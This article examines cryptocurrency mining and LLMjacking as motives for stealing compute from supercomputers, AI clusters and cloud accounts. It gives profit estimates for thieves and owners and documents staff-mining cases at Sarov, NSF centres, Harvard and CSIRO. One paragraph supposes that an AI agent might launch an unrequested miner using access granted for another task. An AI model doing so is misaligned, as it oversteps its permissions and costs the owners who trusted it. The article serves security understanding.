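# Cryptocurrency mining as a motive for breaking into and misusing supercomputers and AI clusters

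## What is mining, and why would anyone steal a computer's time for it?

Cryptocurrency mining is the repetitive computation by which networks such as Bitcoin and Monero issue new coins and agree on which payments have taken place. Anyone with a processor and an internet connection can take part, and the more computing participants do, the more coins they can expect. Hardware and electricity cost money, so some people have mined on other people's machines, including office desktops, cloud servers, research supercomputers and, more recently, the clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) that train and run AI models.

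Compute theft is the use of someone else's processors without permission, whether or not the thief also takes data. Cryptojacking is compute theft to mine cryptocurrency. *Cryptojacking*, a threat report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) covering January 2019 to April 2020, defines the term in much the same way. It adds that victims rarely report cryptojacking and that police have given it little attention, mainly because it does comparatively little harm. Public counts of cases are therefore probably too low.

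Some papers define cryptojacking more narrowly. *Crypto-Hotwire* (Coutinho, Pires and colleagues, 2021) limits it to infecting a machine with mining malware, and coins a separate word for people who sit down at a university computer and start a miner themselves. The wider definition suits supercomputers better, because the person mining on one may well have a valid account.

### Proof of work

A currency without a central bank needs a way to decide who adds the next batch of payments, called a block, to the shared record and collects the new coins that come with it. Proof of work awards the coins to whoever finds a number that passes a test, and finding one takes a lot of computation. The test uses a hash function, which turns any data into a fixed-length string of bits. The same data always produces the same string, but changing one character produces a completely different one, and nobody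 knows how to work backwards from a desired string to data that would produce it.

Suppose the data is the text "Ann pays Bob 5", and the miner must find a number that, when added to the end of the text, gives a hash beginning with four zero bits. The miner tries 0, then 1, then 2, and so on. Each bit of the hash is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so on average one trial in 16 succeeds. Requiring a fifth zero raises the expected number of trials to 32, and a sixth raises it to 64. *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019), a review of mining algorithms by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes requiring leading zeros as the classical way to set the difficulty. Checking the winning number takes only one hash, however long the search took.

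The number of trials that a machine or a whole network makes each second is its hash rate. AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X, a fast desktop processor, makes about 27,000 trials per second on Monero's algorithm, according to benchmarks from early 2026 by SChernykh, in *RandomX v2 testing*. At that speed the doubling soon bites:

| Zero bits | Expected trials | Expected time on one desktop processor |
|---|---|---|
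| 10 | 1,024 | 0.04 seconds |
| 20 | about 1 million | 39 seconds |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 11 hours |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 1.3 years |

Each attempt in the search is independent of the others, so ten million failures bring the miner no closer to success. This makes mining unusually well suited to stolen computer time. The work can be split across any number of machines that don't need to communicate with each other, and if an administrator kills the program after an hour, the thief loses almost nothing that the hour produced. A climate simulation stopped halfway, by contrast, has to restart from its last saved state.

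### Pools and payouts

The bottom row of the table is close to what a lone Monero miner faces. *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an estimated 7.17 billion trials per second across the whole network on 26 October 2026. The network adjusts its difficulty so that someone succeeds about every two minutes, which means a block takes about 860 billion trials on average, equivalent to a little under 40 zero bits. A miner with one desktop processor would wait a year on average for the first reward and would have a 37% chance of earning nothing in that year.

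Most miners reduce their dependence on luck by joining a mining pool, a server that splits the trials among many miners. When any member succeeds, the pool divides the coins in proportion to the computing power each member contributed, as Coutinho and colleagues explain. The pool measures contributions by giving every member an easier target and counting the results that meet it, called shares, which nobody can produce without doing the trials. WhatToMine, a website that tracks mining returns, lists one pool, c3pool, with 2,329 miners and 7% of Monero's hash rate. Many Monero pools require only a payment address to join.

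### Why thieves mine Monero and not Bitcoin

Bitcoin's hash function never changes; only the input does. An engineer can therefore design a chip that computes that one function, many times over in parallel, and can do nothing else. Moyer, in *Intel Blockscale Boosts Mining Profit*, describes one such special-purpose chip from Intel that makes 580 billion trials per second. A core of an ordinary server processor manages millions, so a single chip outruns tens of thousands of cores. Since miners divide a fixed flow of coins according to their share of the total hash rate, and machines full of such chips make up Bitcoin's total, somebody who took over a whole supercomputer for free would still earn next to nothing in bitcoin. (People try anyway: Coutinho and colleagues found Bitcoin miners on their own university's desktops in 2018.)

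Monero's developers wanted to deny specialised hardware an advantage. Since 30 November 2019, their network has used RandomX, an algorithm in which each trial generates and executes random programs, taking about 4.2 million instructions. The RandomX design document explains that the work must therefore use features that general-purpose hardware already has, and that the designers chose ordinary processors (CPUs) over GPUs because more people own them. Howard Chu, who first developed the idea of a randomly generated proof of work for Monero, told the trade press that a chipmaker would basically have to rebuild an entire CPU (FXStreet, 2019). Efficient mining also needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory. GPUs run RandomX poorly. An early estimate by its developers gave one AMD graphics card at most 1,200 trials per second, about as many as a four-core processor.

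That barrier has since weakened. According to CoinPro's *Monero Under Pressure*, the Chinese manufacturer Bitmain released a dedicated RandomX machine, the Antminer X5, in September 2023 and announced a successor, the X9, in January 2026. CriptoNoticias reported that Riccardo Spagni, formerly Monero's lead developer, said the X5 was actually a board of general-purpose processors, which is roughly what one would expect from Chu's argument. The X9 makes a million trials per second at 2,500 watts, or 400 per joule, by WhatToMine's figures. The ordinary processors in SChernykh's benchmarks make about 41 to 318 per joule, not counting the power that the rest of the computer draws. The X9 is therefore about 1.25 to 10 times as efficient, and more once that power is counted, but its lead is still far smaller than that of dedicated machines in Bitcoin mining. On 25 March 2026 the developers released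 a second version of RandomX to narrow the lead again.

Energy efficiency decides whether a miner who pays for power makes a profit. A thief leaves the power bill to the owner, so only trials per second matter, and by that measure about 37 of the desktop processors above match one X9. ENISA gives this as one of two reasons why Monero was the usual choice for cryptojacking. The other is that its payments are hard to trace.

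### Something for GPUs to mine

All this made an AI cluster's CPUs worth hijacking for mining, but its GPUs, by far the more expensive part, became less useful for it. Ethereum, the main coin mined on GPUs, abandoned proof of work in 2022. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025) set out a proof of work based on multiplying large grids of numbers, the main computation in AI, with almost no computation beyond the multiplication itself. A network named Pearl pays miners for this kind of work. It opened on 27 April 2026, according to *Pearl 區塊鏈整合 AI 推論 挖礦獎勵透過 PoUW 模式提供算力* (方, 2026).

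Pearl grew fast, and Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, estimated its hash rate at the equivalent of 320,000 modest gaming GPUs. An H100, a GPU built for AI data centres, counts for seven to nine of these. Judging by their speed, under 4% of the 8,012 machines that Basu examined in one pool were in the H100's class or above. One reason may be that in June a rented H100 earned only slightly more than its rent. Mining on an H100 would be much more profitable for someone who pays no rent.

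Pearl's backers say that a GPU can do useful AI work and mine with the same operations. Basu found that the network accepts grids of random numbers just as readily, and that the most common mining program appears to contain no AI code. A thief therefore needs only the GPU, not an AI model or a customer for its output.

### The parts of a cluster

A cluster is a set of computers joined by a fast network so that they work as one machine, and a supercomputer is a large cluster. Users connect to a login node, a shared computer where they edit programs and prepare jobs but should not run heavy computations. Those run on the compute nodes, often thousands of them, each with many processor cores and, in newer machines, several GPUs. A program called the scheduler decides which compute nodes run each job and records each user's usage.

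A job is a request such as "50 nodes for 24 hours". The scheduler holds it in a queue, starts it when enough nodes are free, and deducts 1,200 node-hours from the project's allocation. On a research machine, a committee usually grants that allocation based on scientific merit. A physicist may control 100,000 node-hours that her project got for free and that she can't legitimately sell, but she could turn them into money by mining cryptocurrency.

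An AI training cluster has nearly the same parts as a supercomputer. Engineers log in and submit jobs, and a scheduler (often Slurm, which many research centres also use) places them on GPU nodes. Shared storage holds the training data and the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. The main differences are commercial. A company usually owns or rents the machine, and every hour on it has a market price. If a cloud provider supplies the machine, web consoles and container-management software give an intruder more ways in than a login node does. Cloud customers can also have their capacity grow automatically with demand, and ENISA points out that this suits a miner well while the customer pays for it.

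### What mining asks of a thief

Mining lets an intruder profit from a break-in without having to find someone who will pay, as most other methods require. A cryptocurrency network pays whoever presents a valid proof, and the proof doesn't show whose processor did the work, so the intruder doesn't need to know anything about the owner or open any files. A data thief, by contrast, has to work out which files are valuable, copy them out and find a buyer. An extortionist needs a victim who will negotiate, and reveals the break-in by making the demand. Someone who resells the processor time has to recruit customers, who may complain or tell others.

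Mining also moves little data. The pool sends out short descriptions of the work, and the miner returns shares. Coutinho and colleagues compared three lab computers mining Monero with three of the same configurations running ordinary desktop programs, and the miners produced similar or less network traffic. The test was small and used slow machines, but the result should carry over to big ones because a pool can raise the target for a fast machine so that it reports no more often than a slow one. Copying out a model's weights, by contrast, adds the entire model to the cluster's outbound traffic, the data it sends to the internet.

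Mining also earns money for as long as it runs, so the thief has a reason to stay unnoticed and do no damage. Each machine earns little, and in the same lab tests the electricity cost far more than the coins were worth. An honest miner would lose money on such hardware, but a thief using a university's machines leaves the university to pay for the electricity.

The same attacker can mine cryptocurrency and steal data. ENISA recorded attackers in 2019 who had added tools for extracting confidential information from their victims to their mining malware. Mining software on a machine is therefore good evidence that someone wanted its processors, but much weaker evidence that they wanted nothing else.

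### Insiders, outsiders and software

An insider who mines cryptocurrency already has an account or a key to the room, so his mining reveals little about how well the owner keeps strangers out. He breaks a rule about what the machine is for, and on a cluster the scheduler may record his mining jobs under his own name, disguised as research.

An outsider has to break in first, with a stolen password or through a flaw in an exposed program. The mining is then a visible sign of a security failure that could have served other purposes. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and install a miner on each, also count as outside break-ins, because a person wrote them to collect cryptocurrency for himself.

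An AI agent, a model that can run commands on a computer, might start a miner that nobody asked for. This case is harder to classify because the agent would be using access that its developers gave it for another task. There would be no stolen password to trace, and perhaps no person seeking the coins.

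## How much does stolen computing earn, and what does it cost the owner?

Proof of work pays for trials, so a miner who makes 1% of a network's trials can expect 1% of its new coins. A thief's expected income is therefore:

> income per day = (stolen hash rate ÷ network hash rate) × coins issued per day × price of one coin × (1 − pool fee)

The network's rules fix the number of coins issued per day, so every machine that joins takes income from the others. (Miners also collect small fees on payments, which the examples below leave out.)

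### A thousand nodes mining Monero

Monero pays miners 0.6 XMR for each block and produces a block every 120 seconds, according to MiningBoard's statistics page *Monero Hashrate*. At 720 blocks a day, miners worldwide share 432 XMR, worth about $207,000 at the mid-November 2026 price of about $480 per coin.

The thief's hash rate is based on the EPYC 7742, a 64-core AMD server processor that many research clusters used around 2020. *AMD EPYC 7742*, a page from the mining-pool company Kryptex, lists its speed as 45,000 trials per second on RandomX at 225 watts. Cluster nodes commonly hold two processors, so a thief who controlled 1,000 such nodes would have 2,000 processors. The network's hash rate below is the October estimate of 7.17 billion trials per second that EconoTimes reported, plus that of the stolen machines. The pool fee is 1%, the upper end of the range in MiningBoard's *Monero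 (XMR) mining*.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Stolen hash rate | 90 million trials per second |
| Network hash rate, including the stolen machines | 7.26 billion trials per second |
| Thief's share | 1.24% |
| Coins per day | 5.36 XMR |
| Value at $480 | $2,571 |
| Value after the pool's 1% fee | $2,545 |

The thief would earn about $2.50 per node per day, or $76,000 a month from the whole cluster. Over a year that would come to roughly $930,000 if the price held and nobody noticed, but few thieves could keep every node of a large research machine busy for that long. The physicist with 100,000 node-hours could earn about $10,600 by using her entire allocation for mining.

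The processor model changes the result only moderately. Kryptex's *AMD EPYC 7773X CPU* gives 40,000 trials per second for another 64-core model, and Kryptex's *AMD EPYC 9354 CPU* gives 33,800 for a newer one with 32 cores. On the slowest of the three, the cluster would earn about a quarter less. Kryptex's own income estimates are higher than the formula's. In September 2026, it estimated the 32-core processor's earnings at 0.92 XMR, apparently for a year, while the formula gives 0.74. Kryptex wants people to mine, so it has some reason to be optimistic, but the table may also be slightly too low.

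The coin's price affects earnings more. Kryptex's figures imply a price of about $383 per XMR at the start of May 2026, and CoinWarz, another statistics site, listed the network's speed as 6.52 billion trials per second later that month. At those values, the same 1,000 nodes would have earned $2,230 a day. With MiningBoard's figures of $609 and 6.89 billion, probably from the autumn, they would have earned $3,360 a day.

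Small thefts earn very little. Some Monero pools pay out only once a member has accumulated 0.25 XMR. A single EPYC 7742 would take about three months to earn that much, while the full cluster would take 70 minutes. This is one reason cryptojackers try to infect as many machines as they can.

### What the owner loses

The 2,000 processors draw 450 kilowatts, or 10,800 kilowatt-hours a day. If power costs less than about 24 cents per kilowatt-hour, the coins are worth more than the electricity the processors use. In the lab test by Coutinho and colleagues, electricity cost far more than the coins were worth. The results differ because server processors do more trials per joule than old desktops. The owner also pays to run the memory and fans and to cool the building, though some of that power would be used even if the nodes were idle.

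On a busy research machine, the centre loses more in computing time than in electricity, most of which it would have used for research anyway. The lost time comes to 24,000 node-hours a day, enough for 20 jobs that each use 50 nodes for 24 hours. Each node has 128 processor cores, so the thief earns about a twelfth of a cent per core-hour (one core running for one hour). A centre that values a core-hour at one cent would lose about $31,000 a day, or 12 times what the thief makes. If the thief used only nodes that nobody had requested, the only losses would be the extra electricity and the wear on the hardware.

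Mining software on one node of an AI training cluster can slow down an entire training job. Training often spreads one model across many GPUs that must exchange results after every step, so they all wait for the slowest. The owner can therefore lose computing time on hundreds of other nodes, while the thief earns coins from only one.

Cloud customers see the loss on their bill. As a test, the security company Trend Micro installed a common Monero miner on one of its own systems, and average processor use rose from 13% to 100%. The company's *Probing the Activities of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency-Mining Groups* equates this to an increase from $20 to $130 a month in the cost of a single cloud machine. Heavy use alone gives the cloud provider no reason to be suspicious.

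The best-known comparison of attackers' earnings with owners' costs is in Lang (2022), *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, which examined TeamTNT, a criminal group that made most of its money by mining on other people's cloud servers. Lang's employer, the security company Sysdig, calculated that victims were billed $53 for every $1 the attackers made. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make*, Sysdig found $8,120 in ten of the group's cryptocurrency wallets and compared it with $430,000 in extra cloud charges. TeamTNT had used more than 10,000 compromised machines, so it earned about 81 cents from each.

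The ratio of 53 comes from one campaign, and it would be lower if Sysdig missed any wallets. It is also four years old, and both the price of Monero and the size of the network have changed since. Still, such a gap has a lasting cause. People who own their processors keep mining Monero as long as the coins cover the electricity, so competition pushes income down towards the cost of power. A cloud bill covers the power as well as the hardware, the building, the staff and the provider's profit.

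### GPUs after Ethereum

Thieves could use GPUs to mine Ethereum until September 2022, when the network switched to proof of stake. Under that system, people add blocks and collect the rewards by locking up coins as a deposit instead of doing computations. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* attributes the change largely to a belief that mining could never also do useful work. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin had called such mining "probably not feasible".

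GPUs could still mine smaller coins, such as Ethereum Classic and Ravencoin, but the formula shows why these could not replace Ethereum. Each network issued a fixed number of coins with a modest total value, which the miners who had left Ethereum now had to share. Mining Monero would also earn little, since a graphics card running RandomX at 1,200 trials per second would make about 3 cents a day at the November price.

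Pearl, a coin that miners earn by multiplying grids of numbers, changed this in the spring of 2026. Basu put its output at about 800 blocks a day, each worth 2,674 PRL. At the June price of $0.76 per PRL, all miners together received $1.63 million a day, nearly eight times as much as Monero's miners would receive in November. An H100 makes about 600 trillion of Pearl's trials per second, 1/40,000 of the network's total, so by the formula it earns $41 a day, or $39 according to Basu's own table. At Basu's rate, a node with eight H100s would earn about $314 a day, more than 120 times as much as the two-processor node mining Monero.

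Those earnings were unstable. Between 22 and 31 May, the price of PRL rose from $0.30 to $1.70, then fell to $0.61. MiningBoard's later listing puts earnings at $0.0218 a day for each trillion trials per second. If MiningBoard and Basu count trials in the same way, an H100 would have earned about $13 a day at that rate, a third of the June figure.

Basu's own mining also brought in less than his formula predicts. He rented several RTX 3090s, gaming GPUs from 2020, and ran the standard mining program for about eight hours. The pool paid him 1.25 PRL. His rental bill of $5.70 implies between 20 and 34 hours of GPU time, which should have produced 5 to 9 PRL at his calculated rate. The pool spreads its payments over its members' recent work, so a short session may have ended before all the money arrived. But if H100s fell short by the same proportion, $39 a day would become less than $10.

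His preprint also uses two prices for PRL, $0.21 and $0.76, in different places. At the lower price, a miner who rents an RTX 3090 loses 72% of the rental cost, and at the higher price the miner roughly breaks even. Whether mining is worthwhile for an honest miner therefore depends on the price, but a thief makes money at either one.

To estimate the owner's loss, Basu recorded asking prices on vast.ai, a marketplace where people rent out GPUs. On 31 May the cheapest H100 cost $1.47 an hour ($35 a day), and the median of ten offers was $4.18 an hour ($100 a day). At the median price, an owner would lose about $2.60 for each dollar that a thief mined in June, and nearly $8 at the later mining rate. These ratios are far below 53, though they come from asking prices rather than an actual theft, and large cloud companies usually charge more than such marketplaces do.

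The difference probably arises because many of Pearl's honest miners rent their GPUs and stay only while the coins cover the rent. Basu estimated that the whole network earned $1.63 million a day and would cost $1.54 million a day to rent. As long as that balance holds, a thief mining Pearl earns close to the rent of a cheap GPU, whereas a thief mining Monero earns closer to the cost of the electricity. Mining on stolen GPUs has become much more profitable than it was between 2022 and early 2026.

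### How firm are the claims about Pearl's size?

Basu's study became widely known for three numbers in the headline of an article on the technology site Tom's Hardware, *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* (Uko, 2026). The three numbers are not equally reliable.

The figure of 320,000 GPUs is in RTX 3090 equivalents. Basu divided the network's hash rate by that of one RTX 3090. Many of the machines he examined were faster than that, so the actual number of cards is probably lower. The 112-megawatt estimate assumes 320,000 cards drawing 350 watts each. It may also be too high, because newer GPUs do more trials per joule.

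The 38% is the average rise in rents for cheap GPUs on vast.ai after the standard mining program became available to download in mid-May. The share of these GPUs in use rose from 57% to 94%. Basu estimates that the monthly bill for a researcher using 100 GPU-hours rose from $15 to $21. Rents for data-centre GPUs, which few people used for Pearl, also rose by 15% over the same period. Basu subtracts this as the effect of general demand for AI and attributes the remaining 23 percentage points to Pearl, at a cost to renters of about $600,000 a year. His method assumes that rents for both kinds of GPU would have followed the same trend without Pearl. Prices were steady for the six months beforehand, which supports that assumption but doesn't prove it.

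Pearl's technical documents contain part of its side of the argument. The designers of its proof of work wanted miners, rather than the network, to choose which grids to multiply, because a company can mine with its own AI work only if it can supply its own numbers. This also lets other miners use random numbers. According to Basu, the designers acknowledge this and regard usefulness as a matter of incentives, and Pearl's white paper describes a planned market in which customers would supply the grids. The AI company Together AI also sells discounted access to a model and covers the discount with mining income. Basu replies that this work runs on the company's own GPUs and doesn't show what the rest of the network computes.

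The dispute matters to a thief only if Pearl builds that market and requires miners to use it. The thief would then need work from paying customers, which would make stolen GPUs harder to use.

### Renting out stolen GPUs

Instead of mining, a thief could rent the GPUs to someone else. At the cheapest vast.ai price, an H100 would bring in $35 a day, slightly less than the $39 from mining Pearl in June but well above the $13 from mining it later. At the median price, renting would earn much more than mining in both periods, although the marketplace takes a cut and a GPU earns nothing while unrented.

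Legitimate owners also choose between renting out their GPUs and mining with them, and some have preferred mining. Basu describes a man who moved five RTX 5090s, fast gaming GPUs, from an AI rental service to mining Pearl and reported in a video that he earned $220 a day. That is $44 per card per day, compared with a median rent of about $29. The comparison makes mining look better than it should, because he made the video during the rush into Pearl and was encouraging viewers to join in.

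Renting out a stolen machine takes much more work than mining on it. The thief needs an account that can receive payments, and he has to give strangers access to the machine without alerting its owner. Customers will want refunds if an administrator restarts the node and kills their jobs. Google's security researchers list "GPU hardware provisioning" among the ways criminals make money from stolen AI resources, and the phrase could cover this kind of renting.

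### Selling access to AI models

LLMjacking is the use of AI models through somebody else's account, so that the victim pays for each request. The name combines "hijacking" with LLM, short for large language model. A thief needs only a working key or a login to a cloud account that can create one. A key is the string of characters that a program sends to an AI provider to identify the paying customer. The models run on the provider's GPUs, so the thief doesn't have to break into a cluster.

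One of the first large operations sold its stolen access openly. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes how a network of bots searched the internet for unprotected AI servers, a second system tested whether they worked, and a website called silver.inc sold access to models from more than 30 providers. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, and prices 40% to 60% below the official ones. The site accepted PayPal as well as cryptocurrency, according to Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*.

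If the seller sold every stolen request at those prices, they would collect 40 to 60 cents for each dollar on the victim's bill. The victim would lose between $1.70 and $2.50 for each dollar the seller earned, about the same as with Pearl in June.

The sums were much larger by the autumn. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that Mandiant, its incident-response business, investigated during the year. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thieves. At silver.inc's lowest prices, the seller would earn $40,000 from a day's use that cost the owner $100,000. The thousand nodes mining Monero would take 16 days to earn that much.

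*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes the most expensive case. A service called Jet Night sold unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, when comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. One of its suppliers used a victim's keys to make more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which ran up nearly $1 million in charges, or almost $2 per request. Google's researchers concluded that Jet Night could make a profit at that price only with stolen keys.

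The million dollars was the victim's loss, not Jet Night's income. Customers pay a flat monthly fee, so they have no reason to limit their use. The number of subscribers is unknown. Nearly 17,000 of them, each paying for one month, would bring in a million dollars, but only 167 would bring in $10,000, about four times what the Monero cluster makes in a day. LLMjacking can therefore pay the thief better than mining, even when most of the stolen value goes to his customers.

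Reselling stolen AI access also takes more organisation than mining. Google's researchers found that one group often breaks in and another sells the access through what they call LLM Mixers, services that pool stolen keys and pass customers' requests through them. The sellers must keep finding new keys as victims cancel the old ones. Jet Night announced several outages to its customers on Telegram, probably caused by cancelled keys. Storefronts, chat channels and payment accounts also give investigators leads, whereas a Monero miner deals only with a mining pool.

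*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several cases thieves had to switch on a cloud account's AI services themselves because the owner had never done so. An ordinary company's cloud account can therefore be worth more to a thief for the AI models it could give access to than for the processors it already runs.

### Is mining still the best-paying use?

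The table sets the options side by side. Incomes are gross and assume that the thief pays for neither hardware nor power.

| Use of the stolen resource | Income to the thief | What the thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| Monero on a node with two server processors | About $2.50 a day | A payment address |
| Pearl on one H100 | About $39 a day in June 2026, later about $13 | A payment address and a buyer for a volatile coin |
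| Renting out one H100 | $35 to $100 a day when occupied, before marketplace fees | Customers, a payment account and a stable machine |
| Reselling access to AI models | 40 to 60 cents per dollar billed, at silver.inc's prices | Customers, a storefront and a steady supply of keys |

Mining Monero remains the obvious choice for a cluster with only ordinary processors, because it earns money from the first hour and needs no customers. For GPUs, the most profitable use depends on the price of PRL, and by the autumn renting them out probably paid better than mining for anyone who could find customers. A thief with a cloud account that can use expensive AI models can usually make the most by selling that access.

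Security companies have reached a similar view. Sysdig calls LLMjacking "the new cryptomining", and Google expects criminals to put it ahead of cryptojacking, according to Muncaster. Both companies sell protection against such thefts. The bills they quote show what victims lost, not how much criminals received, so the forecast is based more on the size of the market than on evidence of criminals' earnings.

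Total income also depends on how long the theft lasts. A victim billed $100,000 for one day will cancel the keys as soon as somebody reads the bill, and a spending limit can stop the theft even earlier. A miner on a research machine with no hourly bill may run for months. Eight H100s mining Pearl at the later rate would earn about $19,000 in half a year. A seller at silver.inc's lowest prices would earn roughly the same from $50,000 of stolen AI use, which takes half a day to steal at $100,000 a day.

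## Which supercomputers were mined on by their own staff and users?

People with legitimate accounts mined on two supercomputers funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), on Harvard's Odyssey cluster, and on two machines at Australia's national science agency. Three employees of a nuclear weapons centre in Sarov, Russia, were convicted in a better-known case, but they probably used ordinary servers, not the supercomputer reported in headlines.

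### Three employees at a nuclear weapons centre

On 9 February 2018, the Research Institute of Experimental Physics in Sarov, a closed Russian city, announced that someone had tried to use its "equipment for personal needs, including so-called mining", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab*. The institute, where scientists made the first Soviet nuclear weapon in 1949, has some of Russia's most powerful supercomputers, on a network kept apart from the internet. Meduza's *The dangers of mining cryptocurrency at work* (2018) reported that Mash, a Telegram channel, had claimed two engineers faced treason charges, which carry up to 20 years in prison.

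On 17 September 2019 the Sarov city court convicted Denis Baykov of computer offences and fined him 450,000 rubles, about $7,000, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019). In October it gave Andrei Shatokhin a four-year suspended sentence and sent Andrei Rybkin to a penal colony for three years and three months. Court materials date the mining to between May and September 2017, according to an Interfax report cited in The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019). Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* gives Rybkin's term as three years and adds a payment of 200,000 rubles. The court also fined Shatokhin.

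Accounts of which computers the men used differ widely. Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018) is typical of the early coverage. The most detailed account from the court's side is Russkevich and Malygin's 2021 law journal article, *Преступления, связанные с обращением криптовалют* ("Crimes Related to Cryptocurrencies"). They summarise the judgment against a man they call B., who is almost certainly Baykov, since the court, date and initial all match.

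| | Press version | Court version |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The centre's supercomputer, capable of a thousand trillion calculations per second (one petaflop) | Servers that B. joined together; "unused work computers" on the local network |
| Link to the internet | The men connected the supercomputer, which gave them away | B. attached a mobile-network modem and mined for several weeks |
| Time of use | No dates | May to September 2017, mostly at night |

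B. knew that the institute banned internet connections and unapproved software on its office network. He built a mining machine from his work servers, connected the modem, and downloaded a mining program and a second program to exchange work and results with a mining pool. His accomplices supervised him. The second program's name suggests that they were mining Ethereum, although nearly every news report said Bitcoin.

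The court version is better supported. The judgment, which is the best evidence available, concerns servers and the institute's office network, and Russkevich and Malygin mention no supercomputer. The court's press service was inconsistent. In September 2019 it apparently told one news agency that Baykov had tried to mine on a supercomputer, but a month later it described unused work computers. The institute's first announcement had mentioned only "equipment", so reporters may have added the supercomputer themselves, knowing that the institute owned several.

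The story that the men were caught while trying to get online also fits badly with the dates. A miner earns nothing without a connection to the network or a pool, so a group that mined for months must have had a working connection for most of that time. That connection may well have led security staff to them eventually. But a defence lawyer, Alexei Kovalyov, told Russian television that the men had written software to avoid detection and mined some coins, and that nobody had detained them on the first day.

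Reports put the damage at about $17,700. According to Russkevich and Malygin, the sum was 1,140,157 rubles, all of it the cost of inspecting and certifying the office network again. The modem had connected a closed network to the internet, which broke the terms of its security certificate. The figure doesn't include the value of the stolen computing, and it can't be used to estimate how much the men mined or earned.

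### Bitcoin on two American supercomputers

The NSF pays for supercomputers at several universities and lets researchers elsewhere use them over the internet. One weekend, staff at one of these supercomputing centres noticed odd behaviour in a user's account, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. They cut the connection and considered whether an intruder had taken over the account. When they contacted the user, he said he had started the programs himself for his research. But the programs were mining bitcoin, according to the *Closeout Memorandum* from the NSF Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog.

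The first centre warned the others, and a second one found bitcoin mining under the same account. The user had started it from his home and office computers in another state. Both centres froze his accounts and those of his whole research group, including colleagues who may not have known about the mining. His institution then searched its computers and found that he had also used them to mine Litecoin, another cryptocurrency.

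He had produced about 78 bitcoins and used more than $152,000 worth of computer time. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (March 2014) valued the coins at $8,000 to $10,000, so the computer time cost 15 to 19 times what they were worth. Supercomputers could still mine a worthwhile number of bitcoins then because the special-purpose chips that now dominate Bitcoin mining had only begun to spread. The researcher was now saying that he had been testing the computers, but neither university had authorised any tests. He had also reached one of the supercomputers through a mirror site in Europe, which investigators thought might have been an attempt to hide what he was doing.

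News reports described the case as a ban, and the NSF did suspend the researcher from funding across the federal government during the investigation. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *OIG Semiannual Report September 2014* (2014) then recommended a three-year debarment, which is a formal exclusion from such funding. It also recommended that the agency recover the cost of the mining and claim the bitcoins as income from the grant. The NSF proposed debarment but settled for an agreement under which the researcher voluntarily excluded himself and did community service. The memorandum mentions no repayment and does not record what became of the coins. At the March 2018 price of $10,800 each, they would have been worth about $840,000.

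### A dogecoin contest at Harvard

Harvard's case, from February 2014, is known mainly through an email that James Cuff, the dean in charge of research computing, sent to users of the Odyssey cluster. He wrote that somebody had set up a dogecoin mining operation that was "consuming significant resources" in order to take part in a mining contest. He had permanently barred the person from all of the university's research computing, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for 'Dogecoin' Mining Operation*.

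Harvard did not name anyone or publish a figure for its losses. The only estimate of what the mining earned comes from a biologist at the university who owned dogecoin. He guessed that several days of mining on Odyssey could have brought in hundreds of dollars, perhaps thousands. He also pointed out that the reward for mining dogecoin was about to halve that week, which would have given a miner a reason to hurry.

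### Two investigations in Australia

On 28 February 2018, federal police searched the Melbourne headquarters of the Bureau of Meteorology, Australia's weather service, and questioned two IT employees. One later went on leave, according to The New Daily's *Weather bureau staff investigated over cryptocurrency operation* (2018). The bureau's director told a Senate hearing that the investigation had been running for a considerable time before the search, according to SBS News' *Weather bureau hit by two Bitcoin scams*.

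The bureau owned a Cray supercomputer capable of 1.6 petaflops, which is probably why people count the case among the supercomputer thefts. Police never said which systems they were investigating, according to iTnews' *BoM IT staffers questioned by police over cryptocurrency mining* (2018), and Gizmodo Australia reported that the Cray was not one of them. Police had laid no charges by early March. In September 2020, Information Age's *CSIRO cryptocurrency miner pleads guilty* still reported only that police had investigated the two men.

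A second investigation, within days of the first, led to a conviction. Jonathan Khoo started in January 2018 as an IT contractor at the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), Australia's national science agency, where he archived data and supported software. He began mining almost at once. In a little over a month he ran 2,903 scripts on two of the agency's supercomputers and earned A$9,422 in Ethereum and Monero, according to iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer*.

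CSIRO noticed that its machines were performing badly and called the police, who searched Khoo's home in March. He confessed almost immediately. The agency put its loss at A$76,668, about eight times his earnings. His mining took computing time from research on pulsars, medicine and climate change, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020). The navy and a cardiac research institute also used the two machines.

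### GPUs in a public relations office

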